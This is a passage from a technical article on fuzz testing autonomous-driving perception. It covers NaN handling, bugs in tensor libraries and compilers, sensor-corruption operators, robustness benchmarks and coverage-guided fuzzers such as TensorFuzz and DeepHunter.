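Two of the bugs RoboFuzz found involved NaN in Turtlesim, a simple simulated robot that comes with ROS for tutorials but uses the same arithmetic as a car's software. In one, a very large turning command made an angle calculation return NaN, and the robot's position then became NaN too. In the other, Turtlesim accepted NaN and infinity as commands.

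Suppose the car has slowed to 10 m/s as it approaches the truck. At 6 m/s² it can stop in 8.3 m, and a last-resort rule applies the brakes when the truck is within 10 m. A programmer could write this rule as "brake if the distance is below 10 m" or as "brake unless the distance is at least 10 m". The two sound identical, and they agree for every ordinary number:

| Measured distance | "Brake if below 10 m" | "Brake unless at least 10 m" |
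|---|---|---|
| 40 m | No braking | No braking |
| 8 m | Brakes | Brakes |
| NaN | No braking | Brakes |
| Infinity | No braking | No braking |

Every such comparison with NaN is false, so the first version leaves the brakes off and the second applies them.

NaN can enter the calculation in several ways. Some LiDAR drivers store NaN for a pulse that never came back. The ROS message for point clouds has a flag that indicates whether a cloud contains such invalid points, and a useful mutation leaves the NaNs in place but sets the flag to indicate that there are none. Dividing zero by zero also produces NaN, for example when the software averages the distances of the points in an empty box.

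Preprocessing can also turn a valid camera frame into undefined values. For some models, it subtracts each image's average brightness and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the pixels vary. In a completely black frame, every pixel equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so every pixel becomes 0/0, even though the original frame had the right shape and every value was between 0 and 255.

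NaN then spreads in ways that depend on the code:

- **Averages.** The truck gives roughly 3,500 LiDAR points at 10 m. If one of them is NaN, so is their average. Giving a suspect sensor a weight of zero doesn't help, because zero times NaN is still NaN.
- **Smoothing.** Many trackers mix the old estimate with the new measurement, for example 0.8 × old + 0.2 × new. After a single NaN measurement, every later estimate is NaN, even if all later frames are perfect. The tracker stays broken until something resets it.
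- **Minimums.** A simple search for the nearest object keeps the first distance and replaces it whenever a later one is smaller. Given 12, NaN and 9, it correctly returns 9. Given NaN, 12 and 9, it returns NaN, because neither 12 nor 9 counts as smaller than NaN. A test with the bad value in the middle would pass.
- **Network layers.** Many networks replace negative numbers with zero between layers. If the code does this with "keep x if x is above zero, otherwise use zero", it also turns NaN into zero. The network's final output then looks normal, and a check for NaN at the end finds nothing. (TensorFuzz searches for inputs that produce NaNs in a model's calculations.)

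The second version of the braking rule is safer here, but one NaN frame would cause an emergency stop, which could be dangerous with another vehicle close behind. A better rule would check whether the distance is a finite number and handle bad values separately, such as by using the camera's estimate while slowing down.

Some "fast math" compiler options can undo either protection. They let the compiler assume that NaN never occurs, so it may treat the two rules as the same or delete the explicit check. The test therefore has to run on the program as compiled for the car. It should insert NaN, both infinities and zero into one field at a time, in different positions, then send good frames and check that the estimate recovers.

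Neither rule protects against a wrong but plausible number. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, describes an extension of RoboFuzz that injects believable but harmful sensor values, such as false distance readings, to expose unsafe control logic.

### Tensor operators, model files and compilers

A model runs on a library such as PyTorch, which supplies the operations that make up the model's layers. Each operation, or operator, takes arrays of numbers, called tensors, and some settings. Code coverage is more useful when fuzzing a library than when passing images through one fixed network, because a library fuzzer also varies the tensors' sizes and number types and the operator's settings, and the library's code branches on those.

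*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (2025) tested this idea with a fuzzer called FlashFuzz, which covered 101% to 213% more code in PyTorch and TensorFlow than the tools it was compared with. In longer runs of eight hours per function, FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had fixed eight of them.

Settings often cause bugs because they have to be compatible with each other. A convolution, for example, slides a small grid of weights across an image. For an image N pixels wide, with P pixels of padding on each side, a grid K pixels wide and a step of S pixels, the output width is (N + 2P − K)/S, rounded down, plus 1. With N = 1,920, P = 0, K = 3 and S = 2, that gives 959. A good fuzzer tries settings at and just past the limit of what this formula allows, such as a grid exactly as wide as the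 padded image and one a pixel wider. If the library computes the size one way when it reserves memory and another way when it writes the result, it can write outside the reserved area.

*GPU-Fuzz* (2026) searches for memory errors of this type by generating operator settings under such constraints. It found 13 new bugs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's library PaddlePaddle, most of them silent. On a graphics processor, a write past the end of one tensor can overwrite part of another without stopping the program, so the model may keep running with corrupted values.

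Wrong results from valid operations are harder to catch. A common approach, differential testing, runs the same operation on a CPU and a GPU and reports a bug if the results differ by more than rounding would explain. This misses any mistake that both versions share. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) describes TransFuzz, which extracts patterns from past PyTorch bugs and uses a language model to apply them to other functions, with checks suited to each pattern. The language model then reviews each test's rationale and behaviour to filter out false alarms.

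TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes in PyTorch, plus 23 crashes in TensorFlow and MindSpore, Huawei's library. Comparing results between the two types of processor would have missed 96% of the silent bugs, and 74% had been in PyTorch for more than three years. Since TransFuzz starts from known bugs, it is probably best at finding similar ones.

Many library bugs can't affect a given car. Its camera model always uses the same image size and the same few dozen operators, so a crash that requires a grid wider than the image won't happen there. Testers should concentrate on the operators the model uses and on the sizes that can change while driving. One such size is the number of occupied grid cells in a LiDAR sweep, which falls to zero if something blocks the sensor completely.

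Before deployment, a compiler usually translates the model into faster code for the car's processor. To fuzz a compiler, a tester generates many small, valid networks, compiles each with and without optimisation, runs both versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The comparison needs a tolerance, because a compiler may legitimately reorder additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but subtracting the two large numbers first gives 1. A compiler that removes a step can produce a much larger difference. Testers should also run the road images through the compiled model, because its accuracy may differ from the accuracy measured on a workstation.

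The model file needs two kinds of test. Its parser can have the same size and length mistakes as an image parser, and the same harness finds them. Damaged weights need a separate test because the file still loads. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.5 changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A digital signature or strong checksum easily detects this damage, so the important test is whether the loader rejects a file that fails the check. Older PyTorch files use a Python format called pickle, which can run commands as it loads, so fuzzing cannot make such a file safe to accept from an untrusted source.

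### Loud and silent failure at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot. On 18 November 2025, a faulty input file for that model caused what Cloudflare (2025) called its worst outage since 2019.

The file lists the features, or properties of a request, that the model uses. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in a database. A query that collected the features didn't specify a database, so it began returning duplicates. Cloudflare's proxies, the programs that handle web requests, had memory reserved for 200 features and normally used about 60. The faulty file had more than 200, and an automatic process sent it to every machine in the network.

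Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time, and the two failed differently. The new proxy detected that the file exceeded the limit, but its code did not handle that error and stopped the worker, so visitors received error pages. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025) recorded these errors from outside the network.

The old proxy gave every request a bot score of zero, which marked all visitors as likely bots. It produced no errors, so monitoring that looked only for error pages would have missed the problem. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real people, while customers who didn't use them saw no effect.

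Even the visible failure was hard to diagnose. The system generated a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of the files were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers initially suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

The silent failure did less damage in this case, so engineers moved two services back to an earlier proxy version during the outage. Which failure is worse depends on what the output controls and what the default value means. A bot score of zero meant "probably a bot", so the old proxy erred towards blocking people. In a car, the equivalent default might be an empty list of objects, which the planner would treat as a clear road. If the detector stopped instead, the planner could at least detect that no new lists were arriving.

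In response, Cloudflare planned to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from users. Fuzzers should likewise test a company's internal files, such as a car's sensor calibrations, maps and lists of object types. A mutation that duplicates every row would have pushed Cloudflare's file past the limit in two steps, from 60 features to 120 and then to 240.

A crash oracle would have caught the fault in the new proxy. For the old proxy, a tester could have sent requests whose scores normally differ widely and reported a failure if they all received the same score. For the car, the tester can load each mutated file, replay a recording of the stopped truck, and report a failure if the object list is empty.

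## Corrupting camera, LiDAR and other sensor data

A fuzzer degrades sensor data with mutation operators, which are functions that take a good frame and a few parameters, such as visibility in metres, and return a degraded frame. It can't make these frames by breaking format rules, because they often meet every requirement for valid input.

### Camera images

The simplest operator adds noise. Each pixel's brightness I, between 0 and 255, becomes I′ = I + n, where n is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ that the tester chooses. This imitates night driving poorly, because in the dark much of the noise comes from random variation in how many photons reach each pixel. A pixel that collects N photons on average varies by about √N photons, or 10% of the average when N is 100 and 50% when N is 4. A better night operator reduces the light, varies each pixel's photon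 count by about √N, and then brightens the result as a camera would.

Motion blur replaces each pixel with the average of L pixels along the direction of movement. If the camera rotates at ω radians a second during an exposure of t seconds, and its focal length is f pixels, then L = f × ω × t. Suppose a bump tilts the car's camera at 20° (0.35 radians) a second. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 10 ms, the blur is 3.5 pixels long. At night the exposure might be 30 ms, which makes the blur about 10 pixels long, while the truck is only 62 pixels wide at 40 m. Night images therefore tend to have more blur as well as more noise, so a night test should include both.

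An exposure operator multiplies each pixel's brightness by a gain g and sets any result above 255 to 255. This cap causes most of the loss of detail. With g = 2, a sky at 220 and a white trailer at 180 both become 255, and the edge between them disappears.

Occlusion mixes the image with whatever covers the lens. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, model raindrops this way, as one of 16 types of camera fault:

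I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × (T × I + (1 − T) × N)

M is 1 where a streak of water covers the pixel and 0 elsewhere, T is the water's transparency, and N is a random brightness that simulates the distortion. A pixel with brightness 200 behind a streak with T = 0.6 and N = 100 becomes 160. Setting T to 0 and N to a dark constant simulates mud.

Simulated mud on a camera lens should stay in the same place in the image while the scene moves behind it. If the fuzzer draws a new mask for every frame, a truck ahead will be visible in many of them, and the tracker can fill the gaps. A fixed patch can cover the truck for 30 frames in a row, which is a much harder test.

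The operator should also run on the full-size image, before preprocessing. Halving an image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of independent pixel noise, so σ = 20 at the sensor becomes σ = 10 at the model's input. Adding noise with σ = 20 after resizing therefore simulates a camera twice as noisy as intended.

### LiDAR scans

A LiDAR measures a distance along a known direction, so most operators should work on the beam's angle and distance and convert to x, y and z afterwards. For example, range noise n should change the distance r to r + n, which moves the point along its beam. Adding separate noise to x, y and z also moves the point sideways, to a direction where the sensor never fired.

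Operators can remove whole LiDAR beams or individual points, and removing beams can hurt detectors more. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both on five detectors that combine camera and LiDAR, using recordings from a 32-beam sensor. Randomly dropping 70%, 80% or 90% of the points left the detectors with 85% to 93% of their normal score, averaged over the three levels. Keeping only 16, 8 or 4 beams left them with 63% to 79%, even though it removes fewer points at each level.

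The example car shows the probable reason. Its 64-beam LiDAR puts about 220 points on the truck at 40 m. Dropping 90% of these points at random leaves about 22, spread over the truck's full height and width. Keeping only every eighth beam leaves about 28 on average, but they lie in one or two horizontal lines, which could as easily come from a low wall.

Points added to a LiDAR scan imitate dust, spray, or pulses from another car's LiDAR. If the sensor reports only one return per pulse, a point added 20 m away should replace an existing point 40 m away on the same beam. To keep added points from blocking one another, *FuzzSense* (Roberts, Teply and colleagues, 2025) places them on a flat mask facing the sensor.

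The operator imitates a knock to the mounting by rotating and shifting the whole scan. Each point p becomes p′ = R × p + d, where R is a rotation and d a displacement. If the truck is 40 m away, a sideways turn of 1° moves it by 0.7 m, and 3° moves it by 2.1 m, enough to put much of it in the next lane. Tilting the scan up or down may be worse. A 1° tilt puts the road surface 40 m ahead 0.7 m too high or too low in the data, so software that removes road points by height could keep the road as an obstacle or delete the bottom of the truck.

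### Random points around Apollo's road

In 2018, Zhou and Sun tested whether a few stray LiDAR points could make Baidu's Apollo miss an obstacle, and they published the experiment in 2019. Apollo uses a detailed map to define a region of interest, which consists of the road and its junctions. A filter should delete every LiDAR point outside this region before a neural network detects obstacles.

Researchers ran Apollo on a recorded LiDAR frame, added points at random places outside the region of interest, and ran it again. Every obstacle in the first result should also be in the second. A rule like this, which links the outputs for an input and its altered version, is called a metamorphic relation. It let the researchers test the software without knowing which obstacles were really there.

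They used 1,000 frames for each number of added points, and counted a failure when the second result contained fewer obstacles than the first:

| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

A normal frame held more than 100,000 points, so even the largest change added less than 1%. In one case, adding 10 points made a pedestrian disappear from the output, and in another, adding 1,000 points removed three cars. Apollo's developers confirmed the problem and suggested retraining the network with altered data.

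The added points had random positions and reflection strengths, so many could not have come from a real sensor. That doesn't weaken this test, because the filter should delete points outside the region whether or not they are plausible. Comparing obstacle counts instead of individual obstacles made the test less strict, since a new false obstacle could hide the loss of a real one.

Two other features of the experiment make it hard to judge from the figures how dangerous the failures are. The relation treats the first result as correct, so it also counts a failure when the extra points eliminate a false detection. The experiment also left out Apollo's tracker, which might have kept track of an obstacle missed in a single frame.

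Other detectors are sensitive to tiny changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) covers five models, including one from Apollo, and reports that removing as few as two LiDAR points can noticeably lower performance. A fuzzer should therefore try very mild corruptions as well as severe ones.

### Radar and positioning

A radar measures an object's distance, direction and closing speed. Its signal can also bounce off a metal barrier on the way and produce a ghost, which is a false object at the mirror image of the real one. If a barrier runs 3 m to the left of the car's path, the ghost of the stopped truck appears 6 m to the left, about 40 m ahead. On a bend, the space behind the barrier may lie straight ahead of the car, so the ghost can cause needless braking.

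The ghost operator needs the barrier's position, the strength of the reflection and the number of frames it lasts. It must also calculate the closing speed, about 14.8 m/s here. A ghost with a random speed would move inconsistently between frames, and the tracker could discard it more easily than a real ghost.

A positioning error can be a jump, which adds a fixed offset from one moment on, or drift, which adds an offset that grows with time: p′ = p + v × (t − t₀). A sideways jump of 3 m within 0.1 s implies a speed of 30 m/s, so a comparison with the wheel sensors should reject it. A drift of 0.1 m/s reaches the same 3 m after 30 s but changes the position by only 1 cm per frame. Either error can put the car in the wrong lane on its map. Software that filters points by map region, as Apollo's does, might then delete a truck's points.

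Positioning errors also damage LiDAR data. At 15 m/s, a car moves 1.5 m during one 0.1 s sweep, so software uses the car's estimated movement to shift the points to where they would have been if all were measured at one instant. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, added small errors to this correction. This corruption was one of the two most damaging of the 27 they tested on one large set of recordings, where it lowered the average score of TransFusion, a camera-LiDAR detector, from 66.4 to 9.0 out of 100.

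### Frozen, late and reordered frames

Timing operators leave each frame's content alone and change when it arrives. Suppose the LiDAR records frames 1 to 8, with the truck 40 m away in frame 1 and 1.5 m closer in each later one:

| Fault | Frames received, one every 0.1 s | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | The truck comes steadily closer |
| Frozen | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 7, 8 | The truck seems to keep its distance |
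| Late by 0.2 s | none, none, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | The truck seems 3 m farther away than it is |
| Repeated | 1, 2, 3 twice, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | One detection may count as two |
| Reordered | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | The truck seems to back away for one frame |
| Unsynchronised | Camera: 2, 3, 4; LiDAR: 1, 2, 3 | The two sensors place the truck 1.5 m apart |

In the second row, the five frozen frames span 0.5 s, and the car travels 7.5 m in that time. When the fifth copy arrives, it still shows the truck at 40 m, although the truck is now 32.5 m away.

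If the copies carry new timestamps, they also give the truck the wrong speed. An object that stays 40 m ahead of a car driving at 15 m/s must also be driving at 15 m/s, so the planner may treat the stopped truck as moving traffic. When frame 7 arrives, the truck is at 31 m and seems to have jumped 9 m in 0.1 s. Some trackers would reject that measurement as an error, which would prolong the effect of the fault.

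The car still has room to stop here, since it needs only 19 m. But suppose the planner brakes hard at the first frame that shows the truck within 22 m, and the LiDAR freezes after a frame that shows it at 24 m. Without the freeze, the car would brake at 21 m and stop about 2 m short of the truck. With the freeze, the next fresh frame arrives at 15 m, and the car hits the truck at 6.7 m/s (24 km/h) unless the camera triggers the brakes first. The frame at which the freeze starts is therefore as important a parameter as its length.

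Each timing fault needs a version with the original timestamps and one with new ones. Keeping the original timestamps tests whether the software detects old data and corrects for the delay. Giving identical frames new timestamps tests whether it compares their contents, which can reveal the fault because two real sweeps from a moving car are practically never identical.

### Keeping the sensors consistent

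Real fog affects the camera and the LiDAR together. If a fuzzer adds fog to the image but leaves the LiDAR scan clean, the detector gets better LiDAR data than it would in real fog. Computing both changes from the same physical quantity avoids this.

For fog, this can be the visibility V. A common definition makes it the distance at which fog reduces contrast to 5%, which gives a fog density of α = 3/V per metre. At a distance r, the image keeps a fraction e^(−αr) of its contrast. The LiDAR pulse has to travel there and back, so it keeps e^(−2αr) of its strength, if the fog weakens laser and visible light equally. For the truck at 40 m:

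| Visibility | Contrast left in the image | LiDAR signal left |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 67% | 45% |
| 150 m | 45% | 20% |
| 50 m | 9% | 0.8% |

Beemelmanns and colleagues used these three visibilities and likewise derived the image fog from the LiDAR fog. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six camera-LiDAR detectors at the same visibilities. Their scores stayed stable at 300 m and 150 m and fell sharply at 50 m. This fits the calculation, in which the LiDAR signal from the truck shrinks by a factor of 25 between 150 m and 50 m.

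Whether a test corrupts one sensor or both can change which detector seems better. Dong and colleagues compared PV-RCNN, which uses only LiDAR, with Focals Conv, which also uses a camera. On clean recordings, PV-RCNN scored 84.4 and Focals Conv scored 85.9. With random noise on the LiDAR points alone, Focals Conv scored 82.1 against PV-RCNN's 65.1, because it still had clean images. In simulated snow, which affected both sensors, Focals Conv scored only 34.8 against 52.4. A test that corrupted only the LiDAR data would have missed this reversal. The size of the reversal is less certain, because the study used a physical model for snow in the scans but visual effects for snow in the images, and the two may not represent the same snowfall.

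If a fuzzer moves an object such as a truck 2 m to the left, it has to change the truck's position in both the camera image and the LiDAR point cloud. It also has to fill in the road that the truck used to block and remove whatever the truck now blocks. Otherwise, a detection failure may be caused by the editing rather than by the truck's new position.

Independent corruption is the right choice when the real cause affects only one sensor, such as a stone cracking the camera's lens or another car's laser interfering with the LiDAR. The sensors should disagree in these tests, which check whether sensor fusion relies on the correct sensor. Independent faults can also overlap, since a cracked lens might stay on the car for weeks and coincide with many brief LiDAR faults.

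### What the corruption benchmarks measured

Early corruption benchmarks for driving often covered only one type of sensor, as Robo3D did for LiDAR. In 2023, Dong and colleagues applied their 27 corruptions, each at five severities, to three public datasets and tested 24 detectors. The table gives some of their mean average precision scores on nuScenes, a collection of city drives. A detector scores 100 if it finds every object and reports no false ones. Scores under corruption are averages over the five severities.

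| Corruption | CenterPoint (LiDAR) | BEVFormer (camera) | BEVFusion (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 41.7 | 68.5 |
| Snow | 55.9 | 5.7 | 62.8 |
| Fog | 43.8 | 32.8 | 54.1 |
| Camera noise (Gaussian) | not applicable | 15.0 | 64.4 |
| LiDAR noise (Gaussian) | 45.8 | not applicable | 60.6 |
| LiDAR sees only part of its field of view | 20.8 | not applicable | 27.2 |
| Error in movement correction | 11.0 | not applicable | 27.6 |
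| One sensor stuck on the previous frame | not applicable | not applicable | 49.0 |
| Average of all corruptions tested | 49.8 | 22.8 | 61.0 |

BEVFusion lost 11% of its score on average, but about 60% when the LiDAR lost part of its view or the movement correction was wrong, so an average can hide the dangerous cases.

Dong and colleagues found that the most accurate detectors on clean data were generally the most accurate on corrupted data as well. Liu and colleagues found no strong link between clean accuracy and resilience, but their resilience score divides a detector's corrupted score by its clean score, so it doesn't reward a high clean score. Of their six detectors, IS-Fusion had the best clean score, 74.0, but kept only 62.1% of it on corrupted data, while CMT kept 67.2% of its 72.9. Multiplying these figures gives corrupted scores of about 46 for IS-Fusion and 49 for CMT, the two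 best of the six. A good clean score is therefore still useful evidence of a good corrupted score, although the detector with the best clean score came second on corrupted data.

MSC-Bench has 16 corruptions at three severities, and six of them combine a camera fault with a LiDAR fault. These pairs revealed a weakness that testing each fault separately would have missed. Losing two to five camera views or 75% to 95% of some LiDAR readings had little effect alone, but the two faults together reduced the scores substantially, probably because each sensor had compensated for the other's missing data.

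The average also depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes. BEVFusion kept 83% of its score in MultiCorrupt and 55% in MSC-Bench, although both benchmarks used the same recordings and type of score. MSC-Bench's combined faults probably account for much of the difference, so neither percentage describes how the detector would perform on the road.

High scores on an old benchmark need careful interpretation. In *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector called RoboDistill on Dong and colleagues' corrupted version of KITTI, an older driving dataset. RoboDistill scored 85.5 in snow, 2.6 points below its result on clean data. Focals Conv, the detector it builds on, scored 34.8 in snow.

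But Song and colleagues had trained the detector's image-processing part on the benchmark's own types of corruption, at all five severities. In rain, this training raised the score from 56.8 to 86.8. This is a sensible way to improve a detector, but the result no longer shows how it would handle a corruption its developers hadn't anticipated. Even with this training, fast-moving objects reduced the detector's score from 88.1 to 53.2.

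### What a search can find

A benchmark tests only the parameters its designers chose, and different choices can give opposite impressions of the same model's robustness. Dong and colleagues disturbed the alignment between camera and LiDAR, as a loose bracket might, and BEVFusion's score on nuScenes barely changed, from 68.45 to 68.39. Beemelmanns and colleagues rotated the alignment by 1° to 3° in 20% to 60% of cases and added a displacement, and BEVFusion lost about 30% of its score. The two teams used different metrics, but that probably can't explain such a large gap.

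A fuzzer can search for the point at which the detector starts to fail. Suppose the detector finds a truck 40 m away when visibility in fog is 150 m but misses it when visibility is 50 m. The fuzzer tests 100 m, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and after seven tests it has located the limit to within a metre. Engineers can compare a limit of, say, 85 m directly with the conditions in which they allow the car to drive, which they can't do with a score averaged over three fog levels.

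Halving the range works only if there is a single limit between passing and failing. Zhou and Sun's results suggest that detectors can also fail after tiny changes, so the fuzzer should test some random values on the apparently safe side of the limit too.

Testing every combination of corruptions quickly becomes impractical. MSC-Bench has ten basic corruptions, which form 45 pairs. With three severities for each corruption, there are 405 combinations. A fault can begin at any of the 40 frames recorded as the car covers the 60 m to the truck. If it can also last from one to ten frames, there are 162,000 combinations. At 30 seconds per simulated run, running them all would take 56 days for this one scene.

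A fuzzer can try far fewer combinations by building on partial successes. If light fog and a 1° rotation lower the detector's confidence in the truck from 0.93 to 0.7, a benchmark that counts boxes above 0.5 still records a normal detection. But the fuzzer can keep those parameters and change them slightly, for example by increasing the rotation to 1.2° or starting the fault two frames later. Without physical limits, a search that rewards low confidence will move towards fog so thick that no detector could find the truck.

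## Guiding the search by watching the model's internals

A neural network runs nearly the same code for every image, so fuzzers look for new behaviour in the numbers it computes along the way. Each unit in the network, or neuron, combines the numbers it receives into one number, called its activation. A picture of a truck might produce a high activation in one neuron and almost none in another, while an empty road produces a different pattern.

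### Counting active neurons

The oldest of these measures is neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced. A neuron counts as covered once any test has pushed its activation above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = (neurons with an activation above t in at least one test) / (all neurons)

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines the measure with a threshold of t = 0, while Guo and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.75 as typical values.

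DeepGauge, a set of finer measures from 2018, includes k-multisection coverage. The tester records each neuron's lowest and highest activation on the training data and divides that range into k equal sections:

k-multisection coverage = (sections that at least one test has reached) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a toy network has four neurons, and each had activations from 0 to 2 during training. With k = 4, the sections are 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2. Three images produce these activations:

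| Neuron | Truck in clear air | Truck in light fog | Empty road | Ever above 0.5? | Sections reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Yes | 2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | No | 1 |

With t = 0.5, neuron coverage is 3/4, or 75%. The k-multisection coverage is 7/16, or about 44%.

A fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would discard the image of the foggy truck, because coverage is 50% both before and after it. A fuzzer guided by the k-multisection score would keep the image, because neuron 1 reaches a new section and the score rises from 25% to 31%.

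The threshold t has a large effect on neuron coverage. The same three images cover 50% of the neurons with t = 1 and 100% with t = 0.25. With t = 0, the first image alone covers 100%.

Neither measure accounts for combinations of activations. Suppose a fourth image gives activations of 1.7, 1.7, 0.8 and 0.3. Neurons 1 and 2 had never been high together, and if one responds to trucks and the other to empty road, the network may be in an unusual and contradictory state. But each activation falls in a section that an earlier image reached, so the new image adds nothing to either score.

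### Comparing whole patterns in TensorFuzz

Odena and Goodfellow designed TensorFuzz to compare whole patterns of activations. For each input in the corpus, it stores a list of activations, called an activation vector. It keeps a new input only if that input's activation vector is farther than a threshold L from the nearest stored vector. When each vector has two activations, the distance between (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) is √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)²).

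Suppose it tracks only the model's raw scores for "empty road" and "vehicle", and L is 0.5:

| Activation vector | Distance to the nearest stored vector | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1.0) | Nothing stored yet | Keep |
| (0.25, 0.95) | √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07 | Discard |
| (1.5, 0.1) | √(1.3² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.58 | Keep |

The second input might be the first image with a little noise, and the third might be the same truck in fog that makes the model favour "empty road". This rule would also keep the toy network's fourth image, which is about 1.41 from its nearest neighbour.

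L is hard to choose. The fuzzer would keep all three inputs above with L = 0.05, but only the first with L = 2. The right value also depends on how many activations the fuzzer tracks. If 1,000 activations each change by 0.02, the distance is 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.63, so the fuzzer would count a trivial change as new at L = 0.5. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the raw output scores or the layer before them.

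TensorFuzz is much more likely to mutate recent inputs than older ones. The probability of picking an input falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each unit of time since it joined the corpus. If one input joins per unit of time, the newest gets about 63% of the picks, the one before it gets 23%, and all the others share 14%. A similar bias toward recent inputs explains why so few seeds led to failures when Vekariya and colleagues tested TensorFuzz's selection rule.

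### What TensorFuzz found

Odena and Goodfellow tested the fuzzer on three tasks, each time against a random search without coverage feedback.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images, and deliberately used a badly written calculation that could produce NaN ("not a number"). The network was 98% accurate on validation data, and no image in MNIST triggered the fault. TensorFuzz found a non-finite value in all 10 of its runs. Random search tried 100,000 samples in each of its 10 runs and never found one. If the two methods were equally good, a split this extreme would occur by chance about one time in 185,000.

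Gradient-based attacks are poorly suited to finding NaN errors because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to becoming NaN. Coverage feedback probably helped because it rewards unusual activations, and arithmetic tends to break down at extreme values. The result is good evidence that coverage feedback helps find numerical faults, but the experimenters planted this one, and a perception failure such as missing a truck need not involve extreme values.

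For the second task, TensorFuzz compared a digit classifier trained in 32-bit arithmetic with a copy that used 16-bit numbers. Developers often reduce precision this way to make models run faster on small processors. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz then altered seed images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on the network's input scale, and found a disagreement for about 70% of the seeds. Random search with the same number of mutations found none. An ordinary test set with thousands of images can therefore miss differences between a car's compiled model and the original.

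The third experiment used a small text generator trained on Shakespeare. TensorFuzz and random search each ran for 24 hours. Both made the model repeat words, but TensorFuzz made it produce six of ten forbidden words, compared with one for random search. Each method ran only once, so luck could explain some of this difference.

### Scheduling and planning mutations

A fuzzer also has to divide its effort among the inputs it has kept. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, took the idea of a schedule from conventional fuzzers and applied it to batches of images:

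1. The fuzzer picks a batch from its pool, with priority for batches it has seldom used.
2. It samples some images from the batch and divides a fixed number of mutations among them.
3. It mutates each image and rejects results that have changed too much. Changes to brightness, contrast, blur and noise can accumulate, but an image and its descendants can undergo only one shift, rotation, shear or change of scale.
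4. It saves images that cause a failure and collects the other mutated images in a new batch.
5. It runs the new batch through the network and adds it to the pool if the batch as a whole increases coverage.

Step 4 removes failed images from the loop, so the search continues from images that the model still classifies correctly. The search is therefore less likely to spend hours producing variations of one mistake. However, the decision in step 5 applies to the whole batch, so one useful image can keep many uninteresting ones in the pool.

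Xie and colleagues' fuzzer lets the tester choose the coverage measure. They tried six measures on seven networks and reported that the feedback substantially raised coverage. The fuzzer also found errors, they reported, including some that appeared only after numerical precision was reduced.

Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019), in *DeepSmartFuzzer*, went further and planned whole sequences of mutations. Their fuzzer treats mutation as a game in which one player chooses a region of the image and the other chooses a change, such as blur. It scores each choice as

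v + e × √(ln N / n)

where v is the choice's estimated value from the coverage gained so far, n is how often the fuzzer has tried it, N is how often it has reached that point in the game, and e is a constant. The second term is large for choices it has rarely tried, so it still explores them occasionally.

The inputs from this method gave higher coverage than those from TensorFuzz and DeepHunter. Higher coverage helps testing only if it leads to finding more errors, or different ones.

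### The case against neuron coverage

Neuron coverage can approach its maximum after very few inputs. Odena and Goodfellow cite a 2018 result by Sun and colleagues, in which 25 random MNIST images brought a digit classifier's coverage close to 100%. After that, a fuzzer that relies on this measure has almost no new coverage to reward, just as AFL has almost no new jumps to find. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that unusual behaviour remained to be found even after coverage reached 100%.

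This doesn't happen with every network and threshold. In *DeepXplore*, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks. So a coverage percentage means little without the threshold, and even with it, comparing different networks is doubtful.

The more serious objection is that coverage may be only weakly related to errors. This is difficult to test because a large test set tends to have higher coverage and expose more errors than a small one, so a correlation between the two could come entirely from size. Adding adversarial images to a set may also raise both coverage and errors because those images are unusual, even if coverage would be useless for finding ordinary mistakes.

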